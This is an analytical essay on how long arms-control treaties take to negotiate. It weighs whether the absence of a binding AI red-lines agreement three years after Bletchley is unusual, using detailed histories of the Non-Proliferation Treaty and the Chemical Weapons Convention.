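# How long treaties take to negotiate, and whether AI diplomacy is late

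## The claim, and the dates from which a treaty's duration is counted

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and issued a non-binding joint declaration. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) places this declaration and the one from the 2024 Seoul summit closer to signalling than to anything institutional. In December 2026, three years after the Bletchley summit, there is still no binding agreement on AI red lines. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, which a declaration or a voluntary pledge does not. An AI red line is a specific use or behaviour of AI that an international agreement would prohibit in all circumstances, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons or building systems that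 can copy themselves without human permission.

An AI treaty already exists, so what is missing is a narrower kind of treaty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 after roughly two years of negotiation. GPPi, a Berlin policy institute, points out that it imposes legal obligations on the states that ratify it. A framework convention sets general duties and institutions and leaves specific limits to later protocols. The Council of Europe's convention requires that AI be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not list forbidden systems.

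Calls for stronger international controls on AI grew in late 2026, but none of them opened negotiations on an agreement. In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A week later, EU ministers proposed a global agreement on controlling the technology's development, according to a Belarusian news site's summary of a Politico story (Хартия'97, *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ*, 2026).

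### The argument and its rival

People who think the three years are unremarkable can put their case in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Binding international prohibitions have usually taken longer than three years to make.
2. Diplomacy on the risks of advanced AI began in November 2023.
3. So the absence of a treaty at the end of 2026 is not evidence that the effort has failed.

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, came close to this view before the Bletchley summit. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, he told people working on AI risk not to despair if the first rules looked weak, since the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons took three decades, and several scares, to become strong. That supports a slightly different kind of patience, because Robichaud was describing how a treaty was strengthened after states had made it, and AI red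 lines have no treaty to strengthen. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, a commentary from Stanford University's centre for international security, also argues that stability can take decades to establish after a new weapon appears, and concludes that negotiations should start at once.

The opposing view is that extra years will not bring an agreement, because the states whose consent matters most don't want one. This argument doesn't depend on treaties being quick. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, write in their summary that international AI governance "has so far failed", though their introduction says only that it is "at risk of failure". They argue that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it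 chooses, so it has no reason to accept international limits. China, in their view, cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained system. On their account, better-designed summits would not change either country's position, and rapid progress is likely only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging.

Anton Leicht agrees about the incentives, and adds that governments are still learning what AI can do and that their priorities shift as they learn. *The Early Death of International AI Governance* gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation. AI then became a matter of economic policy and security, and politicians reopened bargains that officials had already struck. If a treaty went the same way, years of talks would not necessarily bring an agreement closer, because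 the longer they lasted, the more of the early bargain somebody would want to undo.

So the two camps can agree on the first premise and still disagree about whether the years since Bletchley resemble the early years of talks that eventually produced a treaty or of talks that failed. The lack of a treaty so far doesn't settle the question, because both kinds of talks begin without one.

### How states make a multilateral treaty

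Most treaties begin with a warning, when scientists or officials describe a danger or it becomes apparent in use. Warnings have no legal standing and often no clear date. The first formal proposal, meaning the first written proposal by a state or international body for an agreement on the matter, is easier to date. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched a campaign called the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. Under this definition it counts as a warning, despite the eminence of its 300-odd signatories, because private people and organisations made it.

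The next date is that of the negotiating mandate, a decision by states that a named forum will negotiate a treaty rather than just discuss the subject. Diplomats fight over this distinction because talks without a mandate can go on for years with no obligation to produce a text. For example, the UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to WNYC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

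Once delegations have a mandate, they start drafting. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts about this stage on behalf of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security. He found that most drafting happens in small groups. The chair often decides who joins them and assembles the final text that everyone might be able to accept. The voting rules matter as much as the chair. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision. In 2007, a group of states tired of vetoes in the Geneva forum on conventional weapons left to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, in talks that became known as the Oslo Process. They agreed on the goal in advance, gave themselves two years and allowed voting. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) credit those choices,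 along with the presence of civil society groups, for the resulting convention, which 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

A treaty is adopted when the negotiating states settle its final text, but adoption does not bind them. States then sign the treaty to formally endorse the text, which usually does not bind them either. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, and many constitutions require a vote in parliament for this. The treaty enters into force on the date it begins to bind the states that have ratified it, and its text normally specifies how many ratifications are needed.

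States can take a long time to ratify a treaty they have signed, and some never do. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which states adopted in 2013 to regulate weapon sales between countries, but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw. American ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to the UN's current records, 25 of the treaty's 143 signatories have yet to ratify it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 128 arms control agreements to test whether a treaty's design explains the delay. They compared the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether an agreement had two parties or many. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the time between signing and ratification. They suspect domestic politics, but they base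 this on individual cases and earlier literature, not on their data. If they are right, the time to ratification depends on people who mostly took no part in negotiating the treaty.

### Choosing the two dates

A treaty's duration depends on which of the stages above are chosen as its start and end. The text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons, was finished in 1968. That was about 23 years after the first use of the weapon in 1945, 10 years after the first formal proposal in 1958, and under 3 years after the first full American draft in 1965.

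All three figures are correct. Two of them support the premise that prohibitions take longer than three years, and the third contradicts it.

The same thing happens with general statements about treaties. Bennett concludes that most arms control instruments are "decades in the making", while the Council of Europe's convention took about two years. These conflict less than they seem to, because Bennett includes the definitions and verification schemes that officials prepare long before formal talks open, and the two-year figure covers only the talks. Likewise, the cluster munitions ban looks very fast when counted from 2007, but a good deal slower when counted from the stalled discussions that led its sponsors to leave Geneva.

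End dates cause less obvious problems, because writers put a single year in brackets after a treaty's name and rarely say which event it marks. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, who list precedents to show that agreement is possible, date the Non-Proliferation Treaty to 1970, when it entered into force, but the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to 1987, when states adopted it. A note in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes a ban on superintelligent AI, also gives 1970 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gives 1991 for the START treaty on nuclear arsenals, "following nine years of intermittent negotiation". The United States and the Soviet Union signed START that year, and it took effect only in 1994. The choice of event hardly matters in a list of precedents, but it matters in a comparison of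 speeds, because an end date of 1970 raises even the shortest count for the Non-Proliferation Treaty above three years.

The start date for AI diplomacy is also a choice. November 2023 is reasonable for diplomacy on the most advanced systems. Governments took up autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2013, and counting from then would make the wait thirteen years. Counting from 2021, when all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, would make it five. If the count starts with a mandate to negotiate red lines on advanced AI, it has not begun, because no forum has such a mandate.

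Forecasters sometimes count from another point. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS*, a forum post on a possible agreement to restrict dangerous AI training, counts from the moment when concern becomes high enough to make drastic measures possible. Its initial estimate is one to two years from then, though it treats another researcher's figure of four years as a reasonable guideline. Neither number applies to the years since Bletchley unless that moment has come, and people disagree about whether it has.

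A fair comparison counts AI diplomacy and the older treaty from the same kind of event. Bletchley was a first high-level meeting about a danger. It produced no proposed treaty text and no mandate, so it belongs near the warning end of the sequence. Comparing the three years since Bletchley with the time other treaties took from mandate to adoption would unfairly make AI diplomacy look late. Counting the older treaties from the first sign of danger would bias the comparison the other way, because almost any process looks quick compared with 23 years.

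### Base rates, and the talks that drop out of them

The first premise contains the word "usually", so it is a claim about a base rate. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. There has never been a treaty on AI red lines, so any estimate of the base rate depends on which older treaties seem similar enough.

Arms control treaties are the obvious class to compare with, but an imperfect one. Armies hold weapons, whereas companies build most advanced AI, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that a company, unlike an army, can move to a laxer jurisdiction. That is a reason to include environmental treaties, which also restrain industries. But some in Washington and Beijing regard AI as the key to military supremacy, and no government saw refrigerator coolant that way. It therefore makes sense to compare with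 more than one class and check whether the answer changes.

A worse error is selection on success, or measuring durations only for negotiations that ended in a treaty. It is an easy error to make because finished treaties have names, dates and databases, while abandoned talks mostly don't. The precedents in the *Global Call* all ended in an agreed text. Bennett chose ten treaties partly for their ratifications and rates of compliance, which suits a study of what makes treaties work but would make an estimate of how long treaty-making takes unreliable. Wilkinson and colleagues, in the opposing camp, risk the same error when they cite the Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crisis as shocks that produced international rules. They include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale, but a fair test of the theory would also need disasters after which governments did nothing.

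A hypothetical example shows how much leaving out unfinished negotiations can lower the median duration. Suppose six of ten negotiations produced treaties, after 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 12 years, and the other four are still going after 10, 15, 20 and 25 years. The median is 5.5 years for the six that produced treaties but at least 9 years for all ten, because the unfinished talks have already lasted longer than most of the finished ones and could last longer.

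By the end of year three, two of the ten negotiations have produced a treaty, and four of the remaining eight will do so later. The chance of success was 60% at the outset, and it is 50% for talks that have produced nothing after three years. With figures like these, the argument's conclusion is slightly too strong, because three years without a treaty is weak evidence of failure. A negotiation that is doing nothing unusual at year three may still have an even chance of never finishing.

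### Normal and adequate

Records of other treaties are enough to judge, at least roughly, whether AI diplomacy is moving at a normal pace. Whether that pace is adequate depends on whether an agreement arrives before the AI harm it is supposed to prevent. States might negotiate faster than they ever have and still be too late, or negotiate slowly and still be in time because the danger was slow to arrive.

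*What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that international coordination is slow and concludes for that reason that work on a framework treaty should have started years ago. The organisers of the *Global Call* set a deadline of the end of 2026, citing, among other things, forecasts of when AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet unaided, with a median of 2027. They did not refer to how long treaties take, but they made some allowance for slow diplomacy. Their headline demand was for a working agreement by the end of 2026, while their list of next steps asked only that by then a UN resolution invite negotiations or a group of willing states launch them.

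Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law meant to govern it. In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres warned that AI was developing faster than anyone could keep up, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *UN's Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children*. If he is right, a finding that treaties normally take ten years would excuse the diplomats, but it would not reassure anyone else, because AI would still be changing faster than the rules.

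## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 to 1970

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was first proposed in 1958 and adopted in 1968, but for most of that decade states had no draft to negotiate over. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the central articles only at the end of 1966 and finished the text eighteen months later.

### Ireland's campaign, 1958 to 1961

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. That September Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly for an international agreement to close the "nuclear club", in which he already included France. Under it, all other states would agree never to make, buy or possess nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center Digital Archive reproduces his speech.

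The draft resolution Ireland submitted on 17 October was much more modest and asked only for a committee to study the danger. American diplomats disliked it but struggled to oppose it. The American mission reported in a telegram that it could find no way to justify a "no" vote publicly without making the United States appear to favour the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published the telegram.

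Accounts of the outcome differ. According to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), a procedural history of the treaty, the Assembly's committee on disarmament adopted the Irish draft on 31 October. But seven months later Aiken told the Irish parliament, as recorded in the Oireachtas' *Nuclear Disarmament* (1959), that a paragraph recognising the danger had passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, and that he had then withdrawn the resolution. His version is probably right, since he was the sponsor and the vote was recent. Either way, the full Assembly passed nothing on the subject that year.

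In November 1959 the Assembly passed a resolution that mentioned a treaty as one possibility and referred the matter to a disarmament committee of ten states. The committee met in Geneva from March to June 1960 but never discussed it.

A treaty became an agreed goal on 4 December 1961, when the Assembly called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire nuclear weapons. In *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Ronan (1961) explained to his superiors in Dublin how the Irish delegation got the resolution adopted with no votes against. The delegation showed its draft to the main powers in advance and moved the mention of inspection into the preamble to suit the Soviet Union. France could not vote for the text, but reluctantly agreed to stay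 silent while the chairman declared it adopted by acclamation.

The unanimity also depended on the ambiguity of the word "control". The resolution covered the transfer of control, but delegates could disagree about whether sharing a weapon within an alliance transferred control of it. American officials had objected earlier, in another telegram in the National Security Archive, that a ban on giving up control might later be used against new arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons within NATO.

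### The dispute over nuclear sharing

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament opened in Geneva in March 1962, with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairs. It had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither alliance, though France never took its seat. Its task was "general and complete disarmament", so the spread of nuclear weapons came up only in a few clauses of two long, incompatible plans. The General Assembly did not give the committee a mandate to negotiate a treaty on proliferation until 19 November 1965.

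American and Soviet officials began private talks on a separate agreement in 1962, but the talks soon stalled over NATO. The United States was promoting a multilateral force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships that NATO members would jointly own and crew. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the Kennedy administration hoped the force would give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without giving it weapons of its own. The Soviet Union thought the force would give West Germany too large a part, and refused any treaty that permitted it.

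An internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, posted online in 2025, describes how the multilateral force kept its priority over the treaty in Washington. The agency wanted the treaty but repeatedly lost the argument to officials who wanted the force. In 1964 it proposed offering the Soviet Union some reassurance about the force, with little immediate success. China's first nuclear test that October made proliferation more urgent but did not change Washington's priorities. In the spring of 1965 the agency's director, William Foster, warned that setting up the force might take another eighteen months to two years, and that by waiting the United States could end up with neither the force nor a treaty. That summer his colleagues again decided to protect the force.

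The two draft treaties of 1965 support the agency's account, though some caution is due because the agency was describing its own defeats. The American draft of 17 August prohibited transferring nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state without them, and any step that would increase the number of states or organisations with independent power to use them. It would have allowed a joint fleet as long as the United States kept a veto over firing. The Soviet draft of 24 September barred non-nuclear states from any share in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons, even inside an alliance. Read literally, it would also have ended NATO's existing practice of training allied troops to use American warheads in wartime.

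American negotiators were still defending the multilateral force in their draft in August 1965, so the National Security Archive seems premature in writing that it was becoming a non-issue by then. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did not conclude that the project was dead until the summer of 1966. Nearly all European governments opposed the force, and American officials had come to prefer consulting the allies about nuclear planning, which would give West Germany a voice without creating a fleet. None of the senior officials who discussed a new draft that June thought it essential to protect the force.

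This made a deal possible, and the two foreign ministers, Dean Rusk and Andrei Gromyko, agreed on its outline in September and October. Gromyko proposed that the treaty state what was prohibited and leave out what was allowed. Each side could then make a concession without announcing it. The United States accepted wording that ruled out the multilateral force, and the Soviet Union stopped asking for wording that would rule out NATO's existing arrangements.

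Foster tentatively accepted a text that referred to military alliances, but Washington overruled him because the State Department thought that "a public funeral" for the force was too large a concession. In December, Foster and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, settled on a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever".

The dispute therefore blocked agreement for about four years, though it does not explain all of that delay. Non-proliferation was a fairly low priority in Washington until the Chinese test, and in 1963 the powers were busy with a treaty restricting nuclear tests, so an agreement by 1963 looks unlikely even without the multilateral force. The Vietnam War had less direct effect on the talks than the agency's historians would have expected, and the breakthrough came while the war was escalating.

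### The blank article on inspections

The Americans had told their allies about the talks but had not consulted them on the wording. West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, attacked Foster in public, and several months of discussions followed. Written American interpretations eventually satisfied the Germans. Under these, the ban would cover bombs and warheads but not the missiles and aircraft that carried them. NATO could continue to plan jointly and station American weapons in Europe, and a future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members. Foster gave the interpretations to Roshchin in April 1967. Roshchin replied only that unilateral interpretations would not bind the Soviet Union.

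Inspections were harder to agree on. "Safeguards" are the checks that stop a country from diverting material from civilian reactors into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, each had its own system of safeguards. Euratom's non-nuclear members worried that IAEA inspectors would pick up industrial secrets, and that France would gain a commercial advantage because the treaty would exempt nuclear powers from inspection. The Soviet Union objected that Euratom's system let allies inspect one another. In March 1967 the United States suggested giving the two organisations three years to agree on a joint arrangement, after which IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. The Euratom governments rejected the automatic use of IAEA safeguards, and the Soviet Union then rejected a version of the proposal that left it out.

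On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs submitted identical drafts in which Article III, on safeguards, was blank. Other governments could then start work on the rest of the treaty, and they proposed many amendments. American officials were not sure they could complete Article III. In a message from that autumn, also published by the National Security Archive, one of them considered going to the General Assembly in New York with the article still blank, or with three versions of it.

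A Soviet draft of 1 September provided the solution by letting states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". This allowed Euratom to negotiate as a group, although the text did not name it. The United States decided in October to accept the draft with some changes and understandings, and complete drafts followed on 18 January 1968.

Article III made the IAEA responsible for verifying the treaty but left the working arrangements for later. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington, each non-nuclear state has to conclude a separate agreement with the IAEA, and that agreement should take effect within 18 months. The treaty could therefore enter into force before inspections under it began.

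The IAEA inspection system that followed concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that it repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. States greatly strengthened the inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. The negotiators of 1968 finished quickly partly because they left much of the verification work to their successors.

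### The bargain, and the states that refused it

Under the treaty, most countries would forgo nuclear weapons while five others kept them. In September 1965 the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee asked in return that a ban be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to end the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed tying the treaty to disarmament measures, and their draft of August 1967 had no article on disarmament.

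The co-chairs made some concessions over the following months. The complete text had eleven articles instead of eight, which one delegate welcomed (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, 1968). Non-nuclear states kept the right to civilian nuclear energy. The treaty also promised them access to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as engineering. The nuclear powers would carry these out for them, because a peaceful device is indistinguishable from a bomb. All parties agreed to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline, and the co-chairs rejected requests from Burma, India and Romania for specific disarmament measures. Italy, West Germany and Japan had objected to a permanent commitment, and the final treaty had an initial term of 25 years.

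The bargain did not persuade Brazil, which considered the ban on peaceful explosives an affront to its sovereignty, or India, which bordered China and wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Objections like these could have stopped the treaty in Geneva. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports that Roshchin had acknowledged that the committee could not endorse a text without unanimity, but expected to find a procedural way around this. In March 1968 the co-chairs attached their joint draft to the committee's report and sent it to the General Assembly, where no single state had a veto.

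Delegates in New York made further changes, mainly to the preamble and the articles on peaceful uses, according to a chronology from the US government's International Information Programs. On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty with 95 votes in favour. France, Argentina and Brazil abstained. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other states signed on 1 July.

The treaty could take effect only after those three powers and 40 other states had ratified it. The US Senate gave its consent in March 1969, and the treaty took effect on 5 March 1970.

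The treaty took effect in 1970 without two of the five states that it recognises as nuclear powers. France and China joined only in 1992, as Bowdoin College's *A Non-Proliferation Victory* notes, so waiting for them would have delayed it by 22 years.

### What happened to the weapons in the meantime

The number of nuclear states doubled while diplomats worked on the treaty. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and Asterisk dates Israel's secret first weapon to 1967. China tested a thermonuclear weapon less than three years after its first test. The talks put no limit on existing arsenals, which kept growing. The United States had no intercontinental missiles in service in 1958, and by 1967 it had launchers for 1,054.

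Forecasters had expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 1056th Meeting* (1959), a delegate cited American press reports that at least twelve more countries could begin producing them in about five years. In early 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight countries that might acquire them by 1973. A month later, President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. Of McNamara's eight, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, and both had it before the treaty opened for signature.

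It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty produced, because it was in force for only the last three years of the period McNamara's forecast covered. The National Security Archive cites scholars who think there would be many more nuclear states without the treaty, as well as the political scientist Etel Solingen, who gives more weight to leaders' concern for their own political survival. It seems clear that a decade of negotiation did less harm than people in 1963 had reason to fear, partly because so many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to.

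### Where the years went

The intervals below are in years. Signature came 19 days after adoption, so it has no separate column.

| Counted from | To adoption, June 1968 | To entry into force, March 1970 | To France and China joining, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the bomb, August 1945 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 47 |
| First Irish draft resolution, October 1958 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 34 |
| UN resolution calling for an agreement, December 1961 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 31 |
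| First draft treaty, August 1965 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 27 |
| Negotiating mandate, November 1965 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 27 |
| US–Soviet accord on the central articles, December 1966 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 26 |

The table's date for the first formal proposal is arguably somewhat early, because Ireland's draft of October 1958 called only for a study. Counting from the resolution of November 1959, which mentioned an agreement, would shorten the time in that row by about a year.

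Adoption took 9.7 years from the Irish draft, and more than seven of those years passed before any forum had a mandate to negotiate the treaty. Once the Geneva committee had that mandate, the negotiations took less than three years, including a year in which the superpowers were still deadlocked over NATO.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading since at least 1963, but they went three years without a deal, until the United States gave up a weapons project it had valued more than the treaty. Once the two governments agreed on the main prohibition, drafting moved quickly. Other states could still amend the text, and West Germany delayed it for months, but none of them stopped it.

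## The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1968 to 1997

Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in June 1925, at a Geneva conference that had opened the month before. They agreed to give up the weapons themselves in 1992, after talks that began in 1968.

States could conclude the 1925 Geneva Protocol quickly partly because it required little of them. The United States had first proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide to the later talks that Bernauer wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts that many states objected that this would favour countries that already had the weapons or could make them. Many would not accept a ban on production either, so the conference settled for a ban on use in war, which also covered biological weapons. States could still develop and stockpile both, and nobody would check what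 they did. About 40 states reserved some right to use chemical weapons, mostly in retaliation, which reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use them first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

In 1933 Britain proposed a treaty that would also have outlawed peacetime preparations for chemical warfare, but the League of Nations conference that was considering it broke up in 1936. After the Second World War diplomats concentrated on nuclear weapons. They returned to chemical weapons in the late 1960s, largely because the United States was using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

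### From the Geneva agenda to a mandate

In 1968 the Geneva committee that had just dealt with the Non-Proliferation Treaty put chemical and biological weapons on its agenda. Britain suggested treating biological weapons separately, since a treaty on them looked easier. The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a single treaty until March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature thirteen months later. Kenyon writes in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, a history of the weapons and efforts to control them, that the convention fills less than four pages in a standard collection. The convention has no provision for inspections, and a later attempt to add them failed.

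Western governments argued that biological weapons were too unpredictable to be of much military use, so a country that cheated would gain little. Chemical weapons, they said, had worked in war, so a ban on them would need strict inspection. Bernauer advises some scepticism about this argument, because armed forces that valued chemical weapons had their own reasons to keep them.

The biological treaty obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons "in good faith" but set no deadline. Delegations submitted some 60 working papers between 1972 and 1978 without forming a negotiating group. The Soviet bloc's 1972 draft adapted the biological treaty and left each state largely to police itself. Japan suggested in 1974 that states start with the chemicals they could already monitor and add others as inspection methods improved. A British 1976 draft included on-site inspections. Western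 governments insisted on such inspections and Eastern governments rejected them. Kenyon considers this disagreement the main obstacle of the period.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to settle the matter privately, as they had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They announced talks in 1974, began them in 1976 and broke them off in 1980 as relations worsened. They never produced a joint draft, but they agreed that a treaty should cover all chemical weapons at once and give owners ten years to destroy their stocks. They also accepted inspections on request, though the Soviet side understood that a government could refuse them.

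The Geneva forum, called the Conference on Disarmament since 1984, set up a working group on chemical weapons in March 1980. The forum worked by consensus and had 40 members by the end of that decade. In 1984 the group became a committee with a negotiating mandate, and in April George Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a full draft treaty. The mandate covered all work on the treaty "except for its final drafting". Most delegations wanted to delete those words because they suggested a lack of commitment. At the end of 1989 the United States still refused to delete them and had given no public reason.

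### Why the text was hard to write

Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is used to make mustard gas, but it is also a solvent in printing inks. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used in the First World War, are bulk industrial chemicals. A list of banned substances would therefore have harmed legitimate manufacturers, and it would have missed any poison not yet invented.

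The negotiators defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, Walker (2022), a former British arms control official, calls this one of the negotiators' key achievements because it covers future discoveries. The idea cannot explain much of the delay, since the biological treaty had used a similar formula in 1972, but it did create a lot of work. Because the same drum of liquid can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's plans, inspectors need to know what civilian factories are doing.

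The Soviet bloc proposed to avoid part of this problem by banning commercial production of a family of phosphorus compounds used to make nerve agents. Western governments thought this would interfere too much with industry. In 1985 Sweden suggested sorting chemicals by the risk they posed and controlling each group differently, and the final treaty has three lists of this kind. The lists did not cover plants that made none of the listed chemicals but could easily switch to making them. After long discussion, the negotiators required plants to declare themselves if they made more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contained phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

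Companies worried about trade secrets, so the treaty includes an annex on confidentiality. The companies do not seem to have been a major cause of delay. Kenyon writes that industry leaders decided early on that they needed to be seen supporting the treaty. Many governments also tested the inspection procedures in their own countries' factories and reported the results in 1989.

Routine visits to declared factories would not catch a government that hid a factory. The negotiators therefore designed the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at a suspect site in another member's country. The American draft of 1984 gave governments 48 hours' notice and no right to refuse, but it covered only military and government-controlled sites, because the US constitution restricts searches of private property. The Soviet Union wanted all private plants included, and it regarded Western inspection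 proposals in general as a cover for spying.

In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections, and American officials began to worry about their own secrets. The United States had recently revealed its stealth aircraft, developed in secret for years, and foreign inspectors looking for nerve gas might see other secret projects. Britain ran six practice inspections at highly sensitive sites and in 1990 proposed "managed access", under which hosts could cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose only a sample of rooms. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed further protections, which some delegations saw as a retreat. It seems Western governments had been able to demand inspections "anytime, anywhere" without fully working out the consequences for themselves, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

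In the final year of negotiations, delegations still disagreed about how much notice a government should get before an inspection. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), by the committee's chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, records that some delegations wanted to give a government only a few hours to prepare, while one proposal would have allowed six months. His draft allowed up to 48 hours in normal cases and up to 120 when a government had unrelated secrets to protect. A three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council could stop an inspection, but only within 12 hours of the request.

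### The rolling text

The committee kept its work in a single document called the rolling text, which it updated at the end of every session. Wording that all delegations accepted went in as plain text. Disputed or competing versions went in square brackets, and individual reservations went in footnotes. A new provision usually started as an informal paper in a working group. It then moved to an appendix of material for further work and from there into the draft treaty, and every step required consensus.

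In 1984 the committee agreed on a structure for the rolling text, based on the American draft, and hardly changed it afterwards. It added much more detail, and the final treaty has 27 pages of articles and 76 pages of annexes. According to Bernauer, the arrangement helped to "lock in" results while governments still disagreed about inspections, and it showed them what they still had to settle.

But the text was not binding, and governments sometimes tried to reopen parts that had seemed settled. The delegations had long agreed that all production would stop when the treaty took effect. In 1987 France nevertheless proposed letting every member hold a "security stockpile" of 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes for most of the ten-year destruction period, and produce new weapons to build it. Nearly everyone objected, and France withdrew the idea in September 1988. A year later the American government was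 reportedly considering a similar exception for itself, so it could finish building a new type of chemical weapon.

The Conference's schedule contributed to the delay, since it usually met for about six months a year. In 1989, long after the committee had received its mandate, Britain proposed year-round talks on chemical weapons.

### What ended the deadlock

The Soviet position on inspections changed over about five years. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular international inspections of the destruction of weapons. In 1984 it agreed that inspectors could be present continuously, and in January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev promised an early declaration of Soviet stocks. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections. During that year's session, negotiators largely agreed on the treaty's scope and on how to verify the destruction of weapons, and turned more of their attention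 to industry.

Iraq's chemical attacks made the talks more urgent but had less effect on the treaty's text. A UN report confirmed in March 1984 that mustard gas and nerve agent had been used in the Iran–Iraq war, a month before Bush presented the American draft. In 1988 Iraq gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, and pictures of the victims built public support for a ban. Representatives of 149 states met in Paris the following January and called for a treaty as soon as possible. Yet Bernauer found that the 1989 Geneva session made no significant progress on any of the major political questions.

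The United States and the Soviet Union resolved some of those questions between themselves. In September 1989 President Bush offered to cut American stocks by more than 80 per cent if the Soviet Union did the same. Bernauer thought this offered nothing new, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the old weapons. Secretary of State James Baker answered that point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms*, by saying that if the United States replaced the old weapons with new ones, its stocks would end up far above the level Bush proposed. In June 1990 the two presidents signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. At the time the Soviet Union had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States 29,000.

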